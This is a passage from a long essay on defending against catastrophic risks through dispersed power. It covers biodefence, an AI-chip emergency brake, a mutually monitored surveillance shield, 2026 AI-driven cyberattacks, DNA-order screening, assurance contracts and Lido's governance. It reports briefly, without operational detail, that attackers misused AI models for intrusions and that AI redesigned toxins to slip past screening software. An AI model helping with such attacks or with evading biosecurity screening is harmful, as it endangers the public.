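Clean indoor air is Buterin's simplest biological defence. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. If better ventilation and filters halved that, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40 per cent, each would infect 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Nobody would have to know what the virus was or who had released it, which matters because an engineered plague would be very hard to trace. The evidence that cleaner air reduces infections is mixed. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found that mechanical ventilation reduced students' risk of catching Covid-19 by at least 74 per cent, but only 316 of the classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of air filters in Australian care homes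 found no significant reduction in respiratory infections overall.

Buterin points to Community Notes, on the social network X, as a defence against misinformation. Volunteers write corrections, and a correction appears under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. The method is public, so anyone can check it. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life, because most notes arrived after the post had spread. Many people judge the notes, but one company owns X and can change or end the programme.

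All three defences invite free riding. For example, a building's owner pays for air filters that protect every visitor. An accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 funded much of the biological work that Buterin describes, and such a windfall is unlikely to recur. He has also supported quadratic funding, in which a shared fund adds more to projects with many small donors than to projects with a few large ones. He admits that it tends to become a popularity contest and can give nothing to unglamorous software that other software depends on.

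The strongest objection from Buterin's critics was that dangerous AI might arrive years before the defences do, and he took it seriously. He would first make people legally liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. If that proved insufficient, he would support an emergency brake that let industrial AI chips run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. A signature would work for every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

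Requiring all three signatures lets any one body stop everyone's chips, even by accident. If each body had a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, there would be about a 79 per cent chance of the chips stopping at least once in a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce this to about 1.5 per cent, but a single body that noticed a real danger could no longer stop the chips. The brake would be a deliberate chokepoint, and its safety would depend on who could use it to stop the chips. Buterin regards it as temporary, since he expects a laptop to do within about five years what only a supercomputer can do now.

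Bostrom would agree with much of this, but he doubts that defence always catches up. If some weapon remains easier to use than to stop no matter how far technology advances, a head start for the defenders only delays the attack.

### A shield whose members watch one another

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann accept that somebody must then watch for attacks. They propose a "multipolar active shield", made up of many watchers who distrust one another. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, used the term "active shield" in the 1980s for a defence that detects and responds to attacks.

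Suppose each of the forty towns has laboratories that can make DNA to order. Sensors record what every machine makes and immediately encrypt the record. Software compares the record with a list of dangerous sequences that the towns agreed on beforehand. Homomorphic encryption lets the software do this without decrypting the record, which it reveals only if it finds a match. A bomb-sniffing dog works in a similar way, since its handler learns only whether a bag holds explosives.

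A match sends an alarm to all forty towns, and robots shut down the machine. The towns publish the robots' rules and code, so everyone can check in advance what the robots will do. Each town's sensors and robots also monitor those of the other towns. If one town's robots arrested a critic of the mayor without an alarm, the other thirty-nine towns would join to disable them. All the towns would have to switch on their parts of the shield at the same moment, so that no town was protected while its neighbours were defenceless.

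The US National Security Agency once built a prototype a little like the monitoring part, called ThinThread, in which personal data stayed encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency was free to choose whether to keep these protections. It cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without them.

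Peterson, Miller and Duettmann openly acknowledge what could go wrong. Other towns can see when a town's robots attack somebody, but not when its officials secretly copy the private records, because a system designed to hide information is hard for outsiders to inspect. The software also depends on sensors that somebody may have tampered with. If a town disconnects the sensor from one laboratory and feeds the software records from another, even perfect code will give the wrong answer.

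False accusations would also be a serious problem. If the shield covered eight billion people, caught all 8,000 of Bostrom's would-be attackers and accused one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom thought that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the shield could accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

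Switching on at the same moment may be the hardest part. Whichever side finished its shield first would be tempted to use it alone, and the others, fearing this, would have a reason to strike before it was ready. The Foresight chapter and the earlier paper both concede that this problem has no simple answer and that the shield could itself become a permanent military takeover. The paper describes the finished system as holding an effective monopoly of force, which is what libertarians fear in a state. Whether the system stayed safe would depend on the members together remaining stronger than any one of them, a condition the German Confederation failed to meet in 1866. It would also depend on their agreeing about what counts as misbehaviour. Cowen's point about arbitration networks applies here, because members who can shut down a rogue can also shut down an honest dissenter.

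They propose it anyway because they expect automated surveillance and weapons to arrive whatever anyone does, and they want many people to share control when that happens. Their most practical and most modest suggestion is that every armed drone carry a recorder, and that footage of any killing become public after a delay, which could be as long as twenty years.

### Hackers and defenders in 2026

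Computer crime is the best current test of what happens when a harmful capability spreads. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers took software that defenders use to test their own systems and paired it with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that two such testing programs, Artex and Cairn, became free to download this year.

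This partly supports Bostrom's worry, since more people can now attack more targets for less money. But the attackers tried easily guessed passwords and looked for systems carelessly left open to the internet, rather than using new weaknesses. AI found in minutes openings that might have gone unnoticed for years. Because of the resold access, banning open models would not have stopped all of these attacks.

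The annual figures end in August 2026, just before the rise. Over that year the NCSC supported 337 organisations or incidents, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports that the agency handled 429 incidents the year before, 204 of them nationally significant. The apparent fall may come partly from a change in how the agency sorts incidents, but it suggests that nearly a year of increasingly capable AI did not by itself overwhelm the country's defences. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, nevertheless warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

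Defenders have the same tools as attackers and some advantages in using them. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, in which the British government used leading AI models to search its own code and found hundreds of possible flaws in a pilot. An owner can search code that outsiders have never seen and repair a flaw before anyone attacks it. One programmer's repair can then protect every copy of the program. The government is also planning a national "Cyber Shield", in which the NCSC will supply the data and the main platform and private companies will build the defensive tools. This plan is much closer to a polycentric arrangement than to Bostrom's global police.

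The weak point is the organisations that never install the repairs. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through one of four routes, such as deceptive emails and stolen logins. The NCSC sees a widening gap between organisations that use AI to strengthen their security and those that neglect it. A supplier that neglects its security can also harm careful customers if it is hacked. Even so, the evidence favours spreading good defences over restricting everybody's tools, at least for the simple attacks that made up the autumn's rise.

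### Why biology may be different

People can't repair their bodies as quickly as they can repair software. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code, but Britain didn't approve one until nearly eleven months later, by which time about 1.5 million people had died worldwide by official counts. Deaths can't be reversed, and infected people may spread a disease before they feel ill, whereas an organisation can usually disconnect a hacked computer, wipe it and restore its files.

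In cybersecurity, defenders also learn from frequent, survivable attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in a year, and defenders could learn from each one. The first successful attack with an engineered plague might kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it. Finding a flaw is also less useful in biology, because a researcher who discovers how a virus could evade the immune system may help attackers long before anybody has a vaccine.

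Attackers face some obstacles in using biological weapons, because growing and spreading a germ takes practical skill that hacking doesn't. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. It turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI advice could make up for some of the missing skill, so past failures are only limited evidence that future attacks would fail.

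These differences justify stricter control in biology than in computing, but not necessarily making everyone wear a camera. Bostrom also suggests a narrower control, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone who needs it. Since 2009 a group of companies with roughly 80 per cent of the market has voluntarily done something similar, checking who its customers are and whether their orders contain dangerous sequences. A customer they refuse can still try a company outside the group. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

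The update protects people only where companies install it, and a firm that skips the checks can charge less. Voluntary membership can't close that gap, so governments would have to require every seller to screen orders. That would create a new power that somebody could abuse, for example by spying on a rival's research or delaying its orders. But the power would cover only DNA orders, whereas an official who captured Bostrom's freedom tags could watch everyone who might try to remove him.

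## What a network arrangement would need

A law that makes every DNA seller screen its orders gives somebody a narrow power for a stated purpose. A network meant to restrain strong parties will need similar powers to punish members who desert it and to act quickly in a crisis, along with ways to keep those powers narrow. The cases, models and experiments so far suggest eight requirements, each of which an outsider could check before a crisis without taking the members' word.

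| Requirement | Test an outsider could run | A case that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| No member stronger than the rest combined | Compare the largest member with the others that have actually sent help before | German Confederation, 1866 |
| Violations visible to all | Ask each member separately who broke the rules last year, and compare the answers | The 1972 biological weapons treaty |
| A publicly agreed line that triggers a joint response | Describe the same invented incidents to every member and ask which ones would cross the line | Prussia, 1932 |
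| Help promised in advance | Call a surprise drill and count who turns up | Bern, 1798 |
| No shared chokepoint | Remove each supplier on paper and add up what still works | Tornado Cash, 2022 |
| Limits on expulsion | Count the votes it takes, and read the reasons for past expulsions | Visa, before 2003 |
| Affordable exit | Add up what a member would lose by leaving, and find out what happened to those who left | Ethereum's old version, 2022 |
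| Emergency command that expires | Count how often emergency powers ended on time and how often members renewed them | Rome, 82 BC |

A network can fail one of these tests and still last a long time, as the Dutch Republic did with Holland in it.

### The shared fuel supplier

Suppose ten towns form a league against a company with 35 armed ships. The league has 100 ships, but five of the towns buy their fuel from one supplier, and the company can block that supplier's depot.

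**Illustration: a league of ten towns**

| Town | Armed ships | Fuel supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Shared |
| B | 15 | Shared |
| C | 12 | Shared |
| D | 10 | Shared |
| E | 10 | Its own |
| F | 9 | Its own |
| G | 8 | Its own |
| H | 6 | Its own |
| I | 5 | Shared |
| J | 5 | Its own |

If the company blocks the depot, 62 ships stay in port and 38 can still sail. The league holds, though by Lanchester's rule it would have only about 15 ships left after a battle in open water. If J had switched to the shared supplier a year earlier because it was cheaper, only 33 ships could sail, and the company would win. J would have broken no rule and taken no bribe, and the league would still have nearly three times as many ships in total as the company.

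Engineers who run electricity grids plan for this kind of failure by checking that the system would survive the loss of any single power station or line. The league could do the same and pay town I to buy its fuel elsewhere, which would put five more ships at sea. Town I would pay more for fuel every year because of a blockade that might never come, so the other towns would have to share the bill. The check can also miss a dependence further up the supply chain. If all the separate suppliers buy from one refinery, the company can stop the whole fleet by blocking that refinery.

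The league easily passes the test of its largest member's strength, since A has 20 ships and the others have 80 combined. If A's fleet grew by 15 per cent a year and the others' didn't grow, A would overtake them in ten years. The towns could limit each member to well below half of all ships, such as a third, but they would then turn away ships they might need against the company. A member that controls a chokepoint also needs far fewer ships to outweigh the rest. If A owned the shared supplier, it could keep B, C, D and I in port, and it would need 39 ships instead of 81.

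### Agreeing on what counts as an attack

Each town also needs to know about an abuse and to know that the others know. The towns could keep a public log of every ship the company stops, but the company could read it too and see which town complained first. In Cason and Mui's experiments, leaders went after people who had resisted alone. All ten towns could therefore sign every entry, so that the company has no single town to punish.

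Besides a log, the towns need a rule for which incidents deserve a response. If they all agree to stop trading with the company when it holds any member's ship for more than a day, the company could hold ships for twenty-three hours. A rule against "unreasonable" delay would cover this, but the towns might argue about it for weeks while the company carried on. A limit on total delay would work better, such as ten days a year across the whole league.

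A limit can also cover growth that hasn't yet harmed anyone. The towns could agree to act when the company owns a third of the coast's warehouses, while they are still strong enough to stop it. But they would be punishing a company that may simply have grown by being good at its business.

Even a clear trigger for collective action doesn't settle how much each member must do. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members treat an armed attack on one in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each decides what action is necessary. They have invoked this promise only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The vague wording made the treaty easier to sign, but it also lets any member do very little.

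### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

The forty towns' AI agents drew up an assurance contract, in which each pledge counted only if enough other towns signed. The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explained how such contracts work using a village that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. If the villagers finish the dike, each one who helped ends up with 900 and anyone who stayed at home gets 950. A villager who turns up when the others don't loses 100.

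The villagers have two reasons to stay at home. They fear wasting their effort, and they hope for a free ride. The mayor can remove the fear by promising that work will start only if enough people come. He can remove the free ride by requiring everyone to sign, as the towns' first contract for the shared fleet did.

Even so, the villagers might all stay at home, because anyone who expects a neighbour to refuse gains nothing by walking to the town hall to sign. Tabarrok's answer was the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he gives the example of a shared good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each $80. The table adds an invented bonus of $5 and shows one person's gain when the contract needs everyone's signature.

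| | Somebody else refuses | Everybody else signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | $0 | $20 |
| Sign a contract with a refund bonus | $5 | $20 |

With the bonus, each person does better by signing whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant choice. If everyone sees this, everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents this as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that no decentralised price system could supply shared goods at the best level.

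A refund bonus doesn't settle who pays if the contract allows some refusals, as the one that needed 34 of the forty towns did. When the organiser needs only seven of ten signatures, exactly seven people sign in each stable outcome, but the contract doesn't determine which seven.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the project is worth to people. Tabarrok calculated that if he knows only that the values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract in a large group succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing. An essay on LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that the organiser's profit grows only with the square root of group size. By Tabarrok's formula, an organiser could expect to raise about 4 per cent of what the project is worth to 100 people, and about 0.4 per cent of what it is worth to 10,000.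 These contracts are therefore much better suited to ten towns that know one another's interests than to a nation of strangers.

Laboratory experiments support the idea on a small scale. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars towards a project. The project was worth about 600 to a typical group, but no student knew what it was worth to the others.

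| If the project failed, students received | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| Their money back | 43.5 per cent | 86 of 300 |
| Their money and a 20 per cent bonus | 60.5 per cent | 29 of 300 |
| Their money and a 20 per cent bonus on pledges from the first minute | 67.0 per cent | 50 of 300 |

The two kinds of bonus did about equally well, and the difference between their success rates could easily be due to chance. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly hardly ever recovered, probably because people took the slow start as a sign that others meant to free-ride. Success rates tended to fall as the sessions went on, because students learned to wait until the last few seconds to see what others would pledge.

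The same economists later tested a problem closer to the league's, in which several owners must agree to sell before a project can go ahead and an owner who holds out can earn more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed to sell.

Refunds may matter less in other settings. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), another laboratory experiment, almost every group reached its target, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. One difference is that students there got some return even when their group missed its target. In all these experiments the stakes were small, and nobody was paying the students to make the project fail.

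Defence is harder to provide this way than a dike. Tabarrok himself wrote in Cato Unbound that fleets and armies "may require different institutions". Suppose the ten towns sign a defence contract that takes effect at 60 ships. Towns A, B, C, D and I have 62 between them, so they could bring it into force by themselves, but the company could keep all of those ships in port. The contract should therefore count only ships that can sail during a blockade. There are 38, and the league needs at least 36, so it can't spare any of the five towns that own them. Each of the five knows that the league would lose without it, so none can ride free. But this also means that the company could defeat the league by bribing only one of them.

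The contract could discourage towns from keeping their sailors at home by requiring each town to leave a deposit, which it loses if its ships don't arrive after the company crosses the line. Somebody must then hold the deposits and decide whether a town's excuse is good enough, and the towns have to trust that person during a war.

### Leaving and being thrown out

Who can expel whom depends heavily on how the league counts votes. If each ship carries one vote, A, B, C and D have 57 of the 100 votes and can expel the other six towns. If each town has one vote, the six smallest can expel A, although they have only 43 ships between them. The league could require two-thirds of both towns and ships, which means at least seven towns with at least 67 ships between them. Neither the four largest towns nor the six smallest could then expel the others on their own.

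The drawback is that any four towns could protect one another from punishment, even if all four had taken the company's money. The league can reduce this problem by listing the offences that justify expulsion, such as failing to send ships, and by letting someone outside the league hear the case. It also has to consider the ships it would lose. Expelling J for selling its fish too cheaply would leave the other towns with only 33 ships that could sail during a blockade.

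Members also need protection against decisions short of expulsion. Lido, the Ethereum staking service, has one of the most detailed schemes for this. Holders of its governing token vote on changes, but depositors bear the risk if a change goes wrong. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, depositors have been able to delay these decisions since July 2025.

According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, a proposal that the token-holders have approved normally waits four days before it takes effect, and depositors who object can lock their deposits in a special account during that time.

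| Share of deposits that objectors lock up | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 per cent | It takes effect after the normal wait |
| 1 per cent | It waits at least five more days |
| Between 1 and 10 per cent | The wait lengthens, up to 45 days |
| 10 per cent, still there when the wait ends | No proposal takes effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money |

The objectors can't stop a proposal permanently unless the token-holders back down, but they can leave before it affects them, and everyone else must wait while they do. Without that wait, a hostile group of token-holders could change who receives the money during the weeks or months it can take to withdraw a large amount of ether. However, Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that objectors who have already asked to withdraw and then lock up that claim as well may have to wait another 60 to 180 days.

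The scheme could also paralyse Lido, so a committee can push through a blocked proposal after a long deadlock. It has three groups of outside members, two of which must agree. Another committee could switch off the depositors' veto during the first year, in case the software had a dangerous flaw. Lido chose the thresholds using game theory and simulations, which are weaker evidence than a real dispute would be. According to *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a discussion on Lido's forum, the vote that launched the scheme was almost unanimous, but only 5.35 per cent of all tokens were cast in favour.

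A similar rule in the league might let towns with at least ten ships delay a new tax until they had time to leave. The rule should not apply to defence, because the company could then bribe two small towns to keep the fleet in port. Lido also excludes some decisions from its scheme, including how it manages its treasury.

### Command that ends on time

A fleet in battle needs one commander, who might refuse to give up the job afterwards. In a crisis, the Roman Republic gave such power to a temporary official called a dictator. One of the two consuls, the heads of government elected each year, named him to carry out a particular task, usually to win a war. He could command everyone, including the consuls, but had to step down when he finished the task, and could serve for at most six months, about as long as a summer's campaign. The Romans appointed dozens of these dictators up to 202 BC.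 The accounts of the early ones are partly legend, but as far as the record shows, none used the office to keep power.

The office came back 120 years later without its time limit. In 82 BC the general Sulla captured Rome in a civil war, and a new law made him dictator for as long as he thought necessary to reform the state. He had his enemies killed and rewrote the constitution, then resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him that March, and the Romans abolished the office. Augustus, Caesar's heir, refused the dictatorship when the people offered it in 22 BC, but he held most of the power under other titles until he died.

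The six-month limit worked while the dictator's soldiers were farmers who wanted to go home, and while many other leaders were about as strong as he was. By Sulla's time, soldiers served for years and relied on their general to get them land when they retired. A deadline restrains a commander only if other people can remove him once it has passed, so this requirement depends on the one about members' strength. The ten towns could protect themselves by choosing an admiral from a small town such as H and having each town keep paying its own crews.

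Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose without a civil war. Lido needs a way to stop its software quickly during an attack, because an ordinary vote takes many days. *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee* describes the original power, which let a committee pause withdrawals once, for six days, and was due to expire on 1 May 2024. Lido renewed it, and the pause had grown to 11 days by the renewal described in *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026*. In May 2026 token-holders approved, with no votes against, Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker*, which replaced the expiring power with a permanent one and a pause of 21 days.

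Lido had good reasons to make the power permanent. Renewing it every year took a lot of work, and the forum discussion *CircuitBreaker* points out that any gap between expiry and renewal left users unprotected while attacks were becoming cheaper and faster. *CircuitBreaker* also describes strict limits on the permanent version. A committee can pause each part of the software only once before it needs a new vote, it can't touch anyone's money, and it loses its authority if it fails to send a signal at least once a year. Each pause also still has a time limit.

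The committee that can switch off the depositors' veto was due to lose its authority on 20 June 2026. Its supporters asked for another year, partly because AI tools were finding flaws in software that had already passed several audits. In *Cp0x Delegate Thread*, the voter Cp0x described the package containing the extension as "Nothing critical or controversial". Lido's *Committees* still listed the committee in December 2026. These powers are tiny compared with a dictator's, and a public vote had to approve the changes. But the case shows how a deadline can weaken, because every extension may be sensible and voters get used to approving them.

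### Requirements that conflict

Dispersed power slows a network down. Lido made its pause 21 days long to allow for two votes of about five days each, the four-day wait and a week of discussion. If depositors object, the decision takes longer, so another committee can extend the pause. Each check on the token-holders meant that somebody else needed emergency power for longer. The league can avoid part of this by deciding in advance. Its ships could defend any member at once without a vote, while an attack on the company's own harbour would need the approval of most towns.

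Cowen's warning about cartels applies to the deposits too. Suppose a town that fails to send its ships loses a deposit of 10 coins. This will deter it from accepting a bribe of 9 coins, but not one of 15. If the league raises the deposit to 20, it can deter the town from accepting the larger bribe, but it can also force a town to obey an unfair rule that costs it 19. The towns can limit which offences cost a deposit, but any deposit large enough to protect them from the company is also large enough for them to use against one another.

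Openness protects newcomers from the treatment that Cowen and Sutter's Young Guns received, but it also lets the company in. If any town with one ship can join and each town has one vote, the company could set up eleven tiny towns and outvote the original ten. Basing votes on ships would leave the fake towns with little influence but give A, B, C and D a great deal. A waiting period before new members can vote would slow infiltration, but a patient company could wait, and honest newcomers would have to follow rules they had no part in making.

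Easy exit weakens pledges. A town that can leave in a day can leave on the day the company's ships appear. The league could require six months' notice, longer than most attackers would want to wait, but a town that the others were mistreating would have to put up with it for six months. The league might let a town leave the trade rules at once but the defence pledge only after the notice period.

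### What needs a state or a treaty

The towns can meet several of the requirements without anyone's permission. They can check their suppliers, keep a log, agree on a line and hold drills. An organiser can also collect money without a state by using an assurance contract, which needs only a deposit and a clear rule for returning it.

It is harder to see how voluntary members could limit the strength of a party that doesn't want a limit. Neither the company nor a growing A is likely to agree to stay small, so the towns must be able to impose the limit by force. Limits on expulsion also seem to need an outside authority. If a majority breaks its own rules to throw out a member, the member can appeal only to somebody stronger than the majority, as American regulators were in the Visa case. The same is true of a member that leaves and can't get its deposit back from the others.

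No police force enforces treaties between states, so they mostly work when their members gain by keeping them. But each state can tax its own people to pay for what it promised, and a private network can't. Voluntary pledges between companies may also get some support from the threat that governments will impose rules if the pledges fail, which is known as the "shadow of hierarchy".

People who think voluntary order is enough would dispute how much of this needs a state. Friedman would point out that deposits and arbitrators chosen in advance already solve much of the problem, and that 10,000 small agencies would pass the test on strength without any limit. The Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW* puts more weight on technology, in the hope that members who monitor and check one another can replace centralised force. Such members might well catch a town that cheats on its pledges, but they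 could do less against a company whose 35 ships are in plain sight, unless they also had ships and used them.

Cowen would probably reply that these rules make the league a government, with a charter, a judge, compulsory deposits, an admiral and penalties for members who don't fight. He would expect the towns that control the expulsion vote to use it to fix prices, and he would distrust any limit that those towns could vote to change. This is a serious objection to the expulsion rules, but a weaker one to the requirements on fuel, logs and exit, which give the larger towns nothing to use against the smaller ones.

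Advocates of polycentric government would accept that somebody has to enforce the limits, and would ask how strong the enforcer should be. It needs more than 20 ships to overrule A. If it might block the shared fuel depot itself, it should have no more than 37, so that the towns with their own fuel could still defeat it. An enforcer of that size could overrule A, B or C alone, but would need help from other towns if the three joined forces, because together they have 47 ships.
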